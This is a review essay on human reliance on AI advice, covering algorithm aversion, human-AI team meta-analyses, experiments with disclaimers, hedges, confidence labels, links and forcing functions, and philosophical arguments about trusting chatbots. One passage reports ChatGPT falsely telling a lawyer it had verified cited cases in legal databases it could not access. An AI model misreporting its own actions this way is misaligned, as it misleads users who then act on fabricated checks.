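People also reject algorithms because they want control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions even slightly. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, replicated this with 280 people who predicted hourly rentals from a bicycle hire scheme. Showing people how the model worked had no reliable effect. Of the 68 participants who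 predicted better than the model, 67 had access to its predictions, so departing from an algorithm is not always a mistake. People may also reject algorithms because they think algorithms cannot improve. In five studies, *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people used an algorithm more when it was labelled as learning.

Two large meta-analyses from 2025, which pool the results of many studies, both report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) covered 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans and thought the task needed no personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan, coders, not the participants, rated each situation on both points.

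*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21), which was smaller in more realistic experiments and had almost disappeared in the most recent studies. The two meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. *Not all AI is created equal* found the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, whereas *AI aversion or appreciation* found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms. The general conclusion that people's preferences depend on the task is safer than any ranking of types of AI.

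Neither average measures disuse, because a patient who prefers a doctor to an AI system loses accuracy only if the system is better. Many of the pooled studies also measured attitudes, which often differ from what people do.

### When experts have the better adviser

Experts have more reason than most people to rely on their own judgment, but they sometimes rely on it too much. Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 people recruited online. Both groups made forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online group gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, so their forecasts were less accurate than the online group's when the advice came from an algorithm. They seem to have been reluctant to take advice in general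 rather than averse to algorithms in particular.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing radiologists an AI system's predictions for chest X-rays did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though the system was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the predictions and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same image.

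The second mistake can make a radiologist too confident. Suppose the radiologist and the system each look at an image and raise their estimate of the chance of pneumonia from 50 to 80 percent. If their evidence is independent, the combined chance is 94 percent, but if both are reacting to the same shadow, it is still 80 percent. A radiologist can therefore give the system too little weight when it disagrees and too much when it agrees. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working alone.

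Doctors using a chatbot have shown a similar gap. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. But the researchers had written careful instructions for it, while the doctors wrote their own, so although some doctors may have rejected good advice, others may never have received it.

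Later trials have been more encouraging. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors made decisions about treatment and further tests. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone, so there was no sign that they had rejected advice that would have helped them. In Cusacovich and colleagues' trial, an assistant that needed no instructions from doctors also improved their diagnoses. These trials differ in both their tasks and their systems, so they can't show that doctors have become better at using AI in general.

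### Are people and AI better together?

A person using an AI system can do better than they would alone but worse than the system would alone. For example, a nurse might get 70 percent of doses right alone and 75 percent with the help of a chatbot that gets 80 percent right by itself.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that combinations of people and AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. Combinations tended to lose accuracy in decision tasks and did better when creating content, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

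The loss can't be read as a measure of disuse, because a nurse who ignores right answers and one who accepts wrong ones (automation bias) can both do worse than the chatbot. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's chatbots. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more combinations of people and AI should lose accuracy, unless people get better at deciding when to defer. Goh and colleagues' 2025 trial shows that the loss is not inevitable.

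### When refusing good advice is justified

People can have good reasons to refuse advice that they know is accurate. A doctor may have to explain a diagnosis to a patient or a court, and "the system gave it a high score" may not be enough. A parent may not want a technology company to have their child's medical history. A trainee nurse may work out every dose by hand because she needs to be able to do it when the computers are down. Refusing has drawbacks, perhaps including some loss of accuracy, but it helps the doctor give an explanation, keeps the child's history private and gives the nurse practice.

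Some evidence supports the worry about skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop. Still, a hospital would have reason to keep some examinations free of AI, even if doctors find more growths when they use it.

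Such reasons can also be excuses. One way to tell is to ask what would change the person's mind. If a doctor's objection is privacy, she should be willing to use a system that runs entirely on the hospital's own computers. If it is accountability, a clear explanation or a change in who is liable should make a difference. A trainee who wants to keep her skills can write down her own answer before looking at the chatbot's. Someone who still refuses after the stated problem is solved probably has another reason, such as an error they remember or too much confidence in their own judgment.

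Refusing advice is also justified only if the benefits outweigh the risks, which sometimes fall on someone else. A trainee who insists on working out a dose without checking it puts the patient at risk for the sake of her own training. A parent can protect their privacy with much less risk, because they can find out whether a cold remedy contains paracetamol by giving the adviser only its name or by reading the box.

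## Which warnings, sources and interface changes help?

Most people who use chatbots check some of the answers, but hardly anyone checks them all. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they sometimes checked answers, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did.

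Developers have tried warnings, confidence displays, links, explanations and deliberate delays. Each of these improves people's judgement only if it widens the gap between how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

### How people check answers

Respondents to Warren and colleagues' survey most often checked an answer by searching online, looking at the chatbot's sources, or seeing what others had written on the subject. They seldom compared several chatbots or asked the chatbot how confident it was. About 59 percent said they checked to get accurate information for themselves, 52 percent before passing something on, and 39 percent because the subject was important. Four in five had noticed at least one false answer in the previous month.

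People may check less than these answers suggest. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked participants which resources they had used for each question and recorded their clicks. Depending on the group, participants said they had used the linked sources for 64 to 72 percent of questions, but they opened a link for only 31 to 35 percent. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source. One wrote that they assumed the answer was right if a link's title agreed with the AI.

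Checking can also be hard for people who do it for a living. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for tasks from their own work. ChatGPT sometimes gave references in the text, sometimes only in a list, and sometimes not at all. None of the researchers who used Gemini tried its double-check function. Even when a chatbot gives a reference, a researcher has to find out whether the source exists, is any good, and supports what the chatbot wrote.

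### Disclaimers

A general disclaimer appears with every answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. It can help only by prompting people to think harder or look something up.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate aids. Its 400 participants answered two hard questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. By design, about half of the law-school advice was wrong. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a reminder to verify it, a third saw red highlighting on words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and a fourth got reasoning that stopped short of the answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table covers the law-school questions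 on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 |

The disclaimer did best, and only its improvement in the ratio of right to wrong advice followed was statistically significant. But this result rests on two questions, and it was the only significant one among twelve comparisons with the plain version across the two tasks, so it could easily be luck. In the jar task, the disclaimer mostly made people more cautious. The share who moved more than halfway towards the advice fell from 80 to 74 percent when the advice was better than their own guess, and from 61 to 53 percent when it was not.

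Highlighting reduced the rate at which people followed wrong advice by 18 percentage points. It also reduced the rate at which they followed right advice by 14 points, although that drop could be due to chance. If both effects are real, highlighting would lose more right answers than it saved when the adviser was right in more than about 56 percent of disagreements, even if people were always right when the adviser was wrong.

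Participants in Bo and colleagues' study saw the disclaimer at most four times, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore one they see every day. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) looked for signs of this in a small survey of 52 people. They rated short passages of advice on finance, health and AI, with a disclaimer in small type, in bold, in a banner at the top, or not at all. Placement made no reliable difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. The measure is doubtful, though, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.40 for bold type. Some respondents wrote that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest or aware of its limits, and one said it increased their confidence. A disclaimer could plausibly backfire in this way, but a few comments can't show how common that is.

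### Stated uncertainty

A chatbot can hedge individual answers with words such as "I'm not sure, but". Kim and colleagues tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search assistant but taken from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023. Half of these answers were wrong. In two of the groups with AI, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person or in an impersonal form such as "It's not clear, but". Everyone could search the web.

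People who saw first-person hedges got 72.8 percent of the questions right, compared with 63.9 percent for those who saw the same answers without hedges. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. A breakdown by whether the AI was right suggests where the improvement came from:

| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
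| No AI (same questions) | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |

First-person hedges seem to have improved judgement, since people rejected more wrong answers but hardly any more right ones. Yet the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges probably worked by prompting people to search the web themselves, which the first-person group did for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of the others. This group also did better on wrong answers without a hedge than people who saw no hedges at all, so seeing a few hedges may have made them more careful in general.

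Hedges may have done less in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues because participants had little to check the advice against. Doubtful wording lowered their confidence without improving their own answers. A hedge about a medicine is more useful to a parent who has the leaflet to check.

The group without AI got 74.2 percent of questions right and finished each one about half a minute faster than the group whose AI never hedged. That AI was wrong half the time, which is unusually often, so the result doesn't show that people are better off without chatbots in general. Compared with having no AI, unhedged answers raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points when they were right and lowered it by 31.7 points when they were wrong. If people relied on a more accurate system in the same way, it would improve their overall accuracy once it was right more than about three-quarters of the time.

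People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, scoring 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 without hedges. A company that wants people to return therefore has a commercial reason to keep its chatbot sounding sure.

### Confidence labels and percentages

Warren and colleagues also studied how people interpret an explicit confidence rating. They first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what this meant. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the interview. Most preferred percentages to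 labels because percentages seemed more exact.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or clearly wrong. The wrong medical answer, for example, gave a starting dose five times too high. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw one of five indicators:

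- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85 or 30
- icons for sources
- source icons together with confident or doubtful wording

Participants rated the answer's accuracy, their trust in the chatbot and their overall impression of it. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust and impression again.

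The type of indicator made little difference to trust. Before learning whether the answer was right, people trusted the chatbot slightly more with a confidence label or source icons than with a percentage, but the type of indicator accounted for well under 1 percent of the variation in their ratings. After they learned, this effect disappeared. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer had been right and fell by 1.42 if it had been wrong. People trusted medical answers less than the others both before and after.

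The confidence level mattered a little more than its format. People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. The ratings for right and wrong answers were the same, at 3.77 and 3.62. So the confidence level, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right, affected people's judgement as much as the truth did.

Confidence indicators could still be useful even though the effect disappeared, because people don't need one once they know the answer. The disappearance does show that an indicator is unlikely to protect a chatbot's reputation after a mistake. The experiment could not show whether an accurate indicator would help people spot mistakes, because right and wrong answers were equally likely to carry a high rating. It also measured only opinions of a screenshot, so participants did not have to act on the answer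 and could not open the sources.

### Why a confidence signal has to be accurate

Suppose a chatbot recommends 1,000 doses to a hospital, of which 100 are wrong, and marks 200 of the 1,000 as low confidence. A nurse checks only the marked doses and catches every error among them.

| How the chatbot marks doses | Errors she catches | Errors left among the 800 unmarked doses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 20 | 80 |
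| Fairly accurately | 80 | 20 |
| Misleadingly (it is surest when wrong) | 5 | 95 |

With random marks, she does no better than if she had chosen 200 doses at random. She may do worse than with no marks, because they make her feel safe about the unmarked doses. If she would otherwise have checked 300 doses chosen at random, she would have caught 30 errors instead of 20.

A confidence display needs resolution as well as calibration, meaning that it should show higher figures for right answers than for wrong ones. A chatbot that put 90 percent beside each of these doses would be perfectly calibrated, but the nurse would have no reason to check one dose before another. Calibration matters when she decides whether a check is worth the time. If doses marked 99 percent are right only 90 percent of the time, she will skip checks that she ought to make.

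In 2024 *Relying on the Unreliable* found that language models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty in words, but that result is old and is weak evidence about current models. The older models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had internal probabilities that separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so developers could have usefully displayed those probabilities.

Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should err on the side of showing low confidence, because people see following bad advice as worse than missing good advice. This seems sensible up to a point for medicine doses, but users may learn to ignore a display that understates confidence too much, as they do an alarm that is too sensitive.

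### Source links

Links let people check whether an answer is right, which a confidence rating can't do. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links but had agreed not to search for themselves.

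| What came with the answer | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without any aids, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answers sound plausible. Adding only links made people follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones. This is some of the better evidence for any of these aids, but the links were unusually good. They all led to real, relevant pages with mostly accurate information.

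Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and only 45 opened one on all four questions that had links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had links but ignored them. Those who clicked may already have been more careful, and most of them still got the question wrong after opening a relevant page. People took 2.1 minutes to answer when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

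When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links also raised people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. People opened a link on only 28 percent of these questions and answered only 32 percent correctly. Several wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

A chatbot's links may be irrelevant, or lead to a page that doesn't support the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people tend to trust answers with references even if the references are invented, and this trust typically falls once they look the references up. References therefore reassure people who never open them without protecting them from errors. Warren and colleagues' interviewees suggested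 showing the relevant passage of the source beside the answer, so that users could compare the two without leaving the page. This would save time if the chatbot copied the passage accurately.

### Explanations

In the 2025 experiment, explanations made people follow Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, perhaps because reading the reasons felt like having already asked.

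Explanations could still help when an adviser is usually right. If Theta had been right 90 percent of the time and people had reacted in the same way, they would have answered about 72 percent of questions correctly with explanations, 69 percent with links and 63 percent with neither.

An explanation can reveal a mistake by contradicting itself, as three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share just under half. People followed the wrong answers with contradictory explanations 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for those with consistent explanations. The contradictions helped, but most people either missed them or followed the answer anyway.

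Explanations should be most useful when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. If a chatbot writes out a dose calculation, a nurse can check the multiplication faster than she can work out the dose from scratch. A paragraph on why a drug is safe for infants doesn't help her in the same way, because she would have to look up every claim in it.

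### Making people think first

Doctors sometimes use checklists, or pause before settling on a diagnosis, to interrupt their first impressions. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested them with AI advice. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for one with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a percentage whenever the AI was unsure. Others had to choose for themselves, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

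When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people in the forcing groups. The share who picked the right ingredient was 8 percent among those who saw the advice at once and 27 percent in the forcing groups, still well below the 49 percent among people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another, and adding the confidence percentage made no reliable difference.

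Across all the meals, however, people identified the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57 percent) as without it (56 percent). Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, by about five percentage points judging from the averages. Forcing may well have improved their judgement, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so small losses on its good advice cancelled most of the gain. With a more accurate AI, the same effects would lower overall accuracy, though forcing could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than missing a right one.

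People also found the forcing designs more complex, and tended to give lower ratings to the designs that protected them best. On the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing reliably helped only people who said they enjoyed thinking hard. So a tired parent who wants a quick answer may gain less from a delay than a careful parent who would probably have checked anyway.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing measures did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Bo and colleagues also used a forcing measure, a version of the advice that left out the answer, and in the jar task it mostly discouraged people from using the advice, good or bad. The share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91 to 67 percent, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from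 85 to 57 percent. Relative to their time on the question, these participants also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who saw the plain version. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment had already answered once for themselves, which is one of the forcing measures that Buçinca and colleagues tested, so the experiment shows only the effect of adding further measures.

### Training users

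Teaching people about AI's mistakes before they use it would not slow down every answer, but there is less evidence that it works. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical research in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than lessons on common reasoning errors did. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had all taken a course on language models, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. However, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented a larger drop.

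Training might work better if people practised on the system they will use and were told when it was wrong. Such feedback helped participants in the experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, but they only had to tell a chatbot that was always right from one that was always wrong. A chatbot that is right 99 times in 100 would give trainees very few mistakes to learn from, so the trainer would have to collect real errors in advance and mix them into the practice questions.

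## Should a user rely on a chatbot that is known to make mistakes?

A user who gets an answer from a fallible chatbot can ask whether to act on it, whether to believe it, and whether they would know it if they believed it. These questions can have different answers. A hiker who hears thunder should come down from the ridge even if she doesn't believe that lightning will strike it. A lottery ticket holder can reasonably believe that the ticket has lost, because the odds against it are enormous, but many philosophers would deny that the holder knows this before seeing the result.

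### Judging an answer by familiar signs

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, asks whether he should believe what a chatbot tells him if nothing else confirms it. When an online shop lists a product as out of stock, he believes it, although the website is sometimes wrong, and he asks whether a chatbot deserves even that much belief. He considers five methods that people use to judge strangers' claims online and argues that all of them work poorly for chatbots.

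People often accept a claim because it comes from an established authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be such an authority, because it has learned only how people write about the world and has no separate access to it. He compares it with a program trained on everything people have written about chess, including gossip. The program might play well for a while, then make an illegal move or start telling a story about Bobby Fischer.

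Writing style is normally some evidence of knowledge, since a person who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics. A language model learns the style directly, so it can write like a physicist even when the physics is wrong.

Readers can also ask whether a claim is plausible in itself, which Magnus finds useful for rejecting a chatbot's answers but not for accepting them. When he asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, it once attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The thesis's name is enough to show that this is wrong. But a claim that merely sounds plausible is worth believing only if the speaker is asserting it rather than guessing, and readers can't tell which from a chatbot's wording.

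Another method is to test a source on things one already knows. Magnus calls this calibration, which is different from the calibrated trust that human-factors researchers study. If an encyclopedia is right about everything a reader can check, it would be a coincidence if it became unreliable exactly where the reader's knowledge ran out. ChatGPT, however, can easily become unreliable at that point. It gave a fairly good account of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic, and then a wrong account of the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which only a handful of papers mention by that name.

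The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks asking one chatbot several times, or several chatbots once each, adds little. In 2023 a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real, and it replied that it had checked them in legal databases, although it had no access to any. A judge fined him and another lawyer for citing cases that did not exist. Magnus also asks why a reader who consults ordinary sources as well would use the chatbot at all.

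A chatbot that makes mistakes can still be useful, because checking an answer is often much faster than finding one. Someone who can't remember what a tax rule is called can get the name from a chatbot and then read the rule on the government's website.

The argument about authority is also weaker than it looks. The shop's website has no concern for the truth, yet Magnus believes it, presumably because what it displays depends on what is in the warehouse. A chatbot that looks up doses in a hospital database is connected to the facts in a similar way, but the version of ChatGPT he tested was not. The chess comparison is also outdated, because helping to prove a new theorem takes more than sounding like a mathematician. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best figure of 240.

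Magnus's points about style and about testing a source hold up better. They fit the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Magnus concludes only that people should not trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly. A good record on the kind of question they are asking would be such a reason.

### Reliable but unsafe

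Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that chatbots are usually right and argues that they are untrustworthy anyway. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. It is appropriate to rely on something only if the result one is counting on could not easily fail to happen. Pritchard calls such a result safe.
2. A result can be highly probable without being safe.
3. A chatbot's answers are usually true, but they could easily be false.
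4. So it is not appropriate to rely on a chatbot's word alone, and chatbots are untrustworthy sources of information.
5. A belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false.
6. So nobody gains knowledge just by trusting a chatbot.

Two examples support the second step. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but, because of a design flaw, comes close to failing on every jump. It is statistically reliable, but few people would want to use it. In the other example, a person reasons from the odds that their lottery ticket has lost. They are almost certainly right, but if a few balls had fallen differently, the same reasoning would have led them to a false belief, so Pritchard denies that they know the ticket has lost. A person who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because the newspaper takes care to print the right numbers. A misprint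 may well be more probable than a win, so probability alone can't explain the difference between the two people.

To support the third step, Pritchard points to hallucinations and similar errors. For example, a model may describe one image correctly and get another completely wrong, even though the two differ only slightly in their pixels and look identical to a person. He takes these errors as evidence of what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". On this view, a model usually gives true answers because it has learned to imitate experts, but it isn't trying to get things right.

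The conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge by using a chatbot together with independent support. A parent who gets a dose from a chatbot and finds the same dose on the medicine's leaflet knows the correct dose, because a wrong one would not have matched the leaflet.

### How easily is "easily"?

Pritchard judges how easily something could happen by how little would have to change for it to happen. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a user can test how easily one could be wrong by asking the same question many times, or rewording it slightly, and seeing whether the answer changes. If a hundred versions of the question all get the right answer, the chatbot probably could not easily have been wrong, but five wrong answers would show that it could.

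Humanity's First Exam tests models on families of similar, easy questions. The best model made a mistake in about one in thirteen families. Its right answers in those families were unsafe in Pritchard's sense, because a slightly different question produced a wrong answer. The results showed no sign of this in the other families.

Safety therefore seems to vary with the question, as Kalai and colleagues' results on birthdays and capitals suggest. It also varies between models. Pritchard assesses generative AI as a whole, which may overlook these differences.

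Pritchard could reply that users can't tell which answers are safe, because the chatbot gives them all in the same tone. This is often true, but a user can usually recognise a very common question. A deeper difficulty is what philosophers call the generality problem. The parent's belief can be correctly described as coming from a chatbot, from this chatbot, or from this chatbot's answer about a common medicine. Each description has its own error rate, and Pritchard doesn't explain which one matters.

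It is also unclear whether human experts would pass his test. Pritchard says their errors differ in kind from a chatbot's because experts are at least trying to be accurate. But the third step concerns how easily errors happen, whatever their cause. A pharmacist may be trying hard after a twelve-hour shift and still come close to reading from the wrong row of a table. If people can gain knowledge from her, they can probably gain it from a good chatbot on an easy question. Otherwise, people know much less than they think, and the problem is not specific to chatbots.

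Pritchard also argues that chatbots don't deserve the kind of trust that people place in one another, because a trustworthy informant must believe what they tell you. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist teaches evolution well because it is her job. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but he thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out that she didn't believe what she taught. Lackey herself used the example to argue that pupils can gain knowledge from a teacher who lacks it. If she is right, a chatbot's lack of beliefs doesn't prevent its users from learning from it.

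### Acting without knowing

Even if a chatbot's word never gives knowledge, a user may have good reason to act on it. *In Trust We Trust* (Levy 2022) describes a climber who uses a frayed rope to get past a crevasse because her other options are worse. She doesn't know that the rope will hold, and Levy says she doesn't trust it, but it is sensible for her to rely on it. Pritchard's first step is therefore too strong if it applies to every kind of reliance.

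Pritchard's own examples don't show that people should act only on what they know. He points out that you would be appalled if someone tore up your lottery ticket merely because the odds were against it. But tearing it up gains nothing and gives up a small chance of a fortune, which is enough to explain the reaction. A one-in-100 chance of death is too high for a parachute jump made for fun, whether the parachute nearly fails every time or opens perfectly on 99 jumps and fails on the hundredth. Pritchard says that parachutists carry a reserve so that they could not easily end up without an open parachute, but a reserve also makes death less likely. If each parachute fails once in 100 jumps, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail only once in 10,000.

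People can act on probabilities. A parent who doesn't know whether the dose a chatbot gives is right may still know that the chatbot gets about 95 percent of such questions right, and can use this to decide whether to check the leaflet. The figure is also a reasonable guide to how confident the parent should be in the answer, and whether being about 95 percent confident counts as believing it makes little practical difference.

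### Levy's case against constant vigilance

Levy argues against the advice to be more careful about trusting other people, though the same advice seems obvious for chatbots that make mistakes. He gives two examples from academic life. In one, three authors sent twenty hoax articles to journals in fields such as gender studies, which had accepted seven by the time the hoax came to light. In the other, many academics on Twitter believed in an anonymous anthropologist whom a neuroscientist had made up. One of those taken in wrote afterwards that "we should have known", but Levy thinks they had behaved responsibly.

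He gives two main reasons. One is that no scientist would have time to check more than a tiny fraction of the work they rely on, even if they did nothing else. The other is that signs of dishonesty are ambiguous, so people who start looking for them soon find them everywhere. Since most sources are honest, those people will mostly reject good ones. The same can happen with a chatbot. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, and a wary user who judges answers by how they sound rejects 60 percent of the wrong ones and 20 percent of the right ones. The user avoids 30 errors but also rejects 190 right answers.

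Levy recommends trusting by default and leaving most of the vigilance to two other safeguards. One is people's automatic sense that something is off, which prompts them to look harder only when there is a reason to. The other is their networks of reviewers, colleagues and journalists, who catch many frauds between them. *Caveat Usor*, a short paper that draws on Levy, similarly advises AI users to be ready to stop trusting a system when signs of a fault appear, but not to search for them, because actively searching would be incompatible with trust.

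Levy's point about time applies fully to chatbots. His point about ambiguous signs applies to users who judge answers by their tone, but much less to those who can check them against a leaflet, since a good answer passes the check and the parent can still use it. His two safeguards are weaker for chatbots than for people. A made-up answer often reads just like a true one, so it may not trigger a user's automatic sense that something is off. Networks need several people to see the same claim, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's reply.

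Companies could supply some of the missing network. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing the model on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors, so one user's complaint can help protect others. But individuals still have to do much of the checking. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* tells users to treat ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source" and always to verify quotations, data and technical information. Someone who followed this advice fully would lose much of the time the chatbot had saved. Levy's argument is a good reason for companies to do more of the checking, since they can correct an error once for everybody, but it doesn't justify a parent skipping a leaflet that takes half a minute to read.

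### How often current chatbots are wrong

To decide which answers to check, users need some idea of how often a chatbot is wrong. Magnus argues, and recent measurements support him, that no single figure could give them this, because error rates depend on the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and can change whenever a company adjusts its model.

Error rates from ordinary conversations are the most useful, but the ones available are for older models. OpenAI's own chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, covers real ChatGPT questions with web search switched on. GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model, got 4.5 percent of its factual claims wrong, and 4.8 percent of its answers contained a major error. The older GPT-4o got 12.9 percent of its claims wrong, and 20.6 percent of its answers contained a major error.

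Many answers can contain a mistake even when the error rate per claim is low. GPT-5 Thinking made an average of 7.2 correct claims and about 0.34 incorrect ones per answer. If the errors were spread at random, nearly 30 percent of its answers would contain at least one, though most of the errors would be minor.

Measured error rates also depend heavily on the choice of questions and the method of grading. Aigazine reports that in later tests by OpenAI, 1.1 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong, about a quarter of the figure in the chart, but 7.3 percent of its answers had a major error, which is higher than in the chart. For its successor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, the figures were 0.8 and 5.8 percent.

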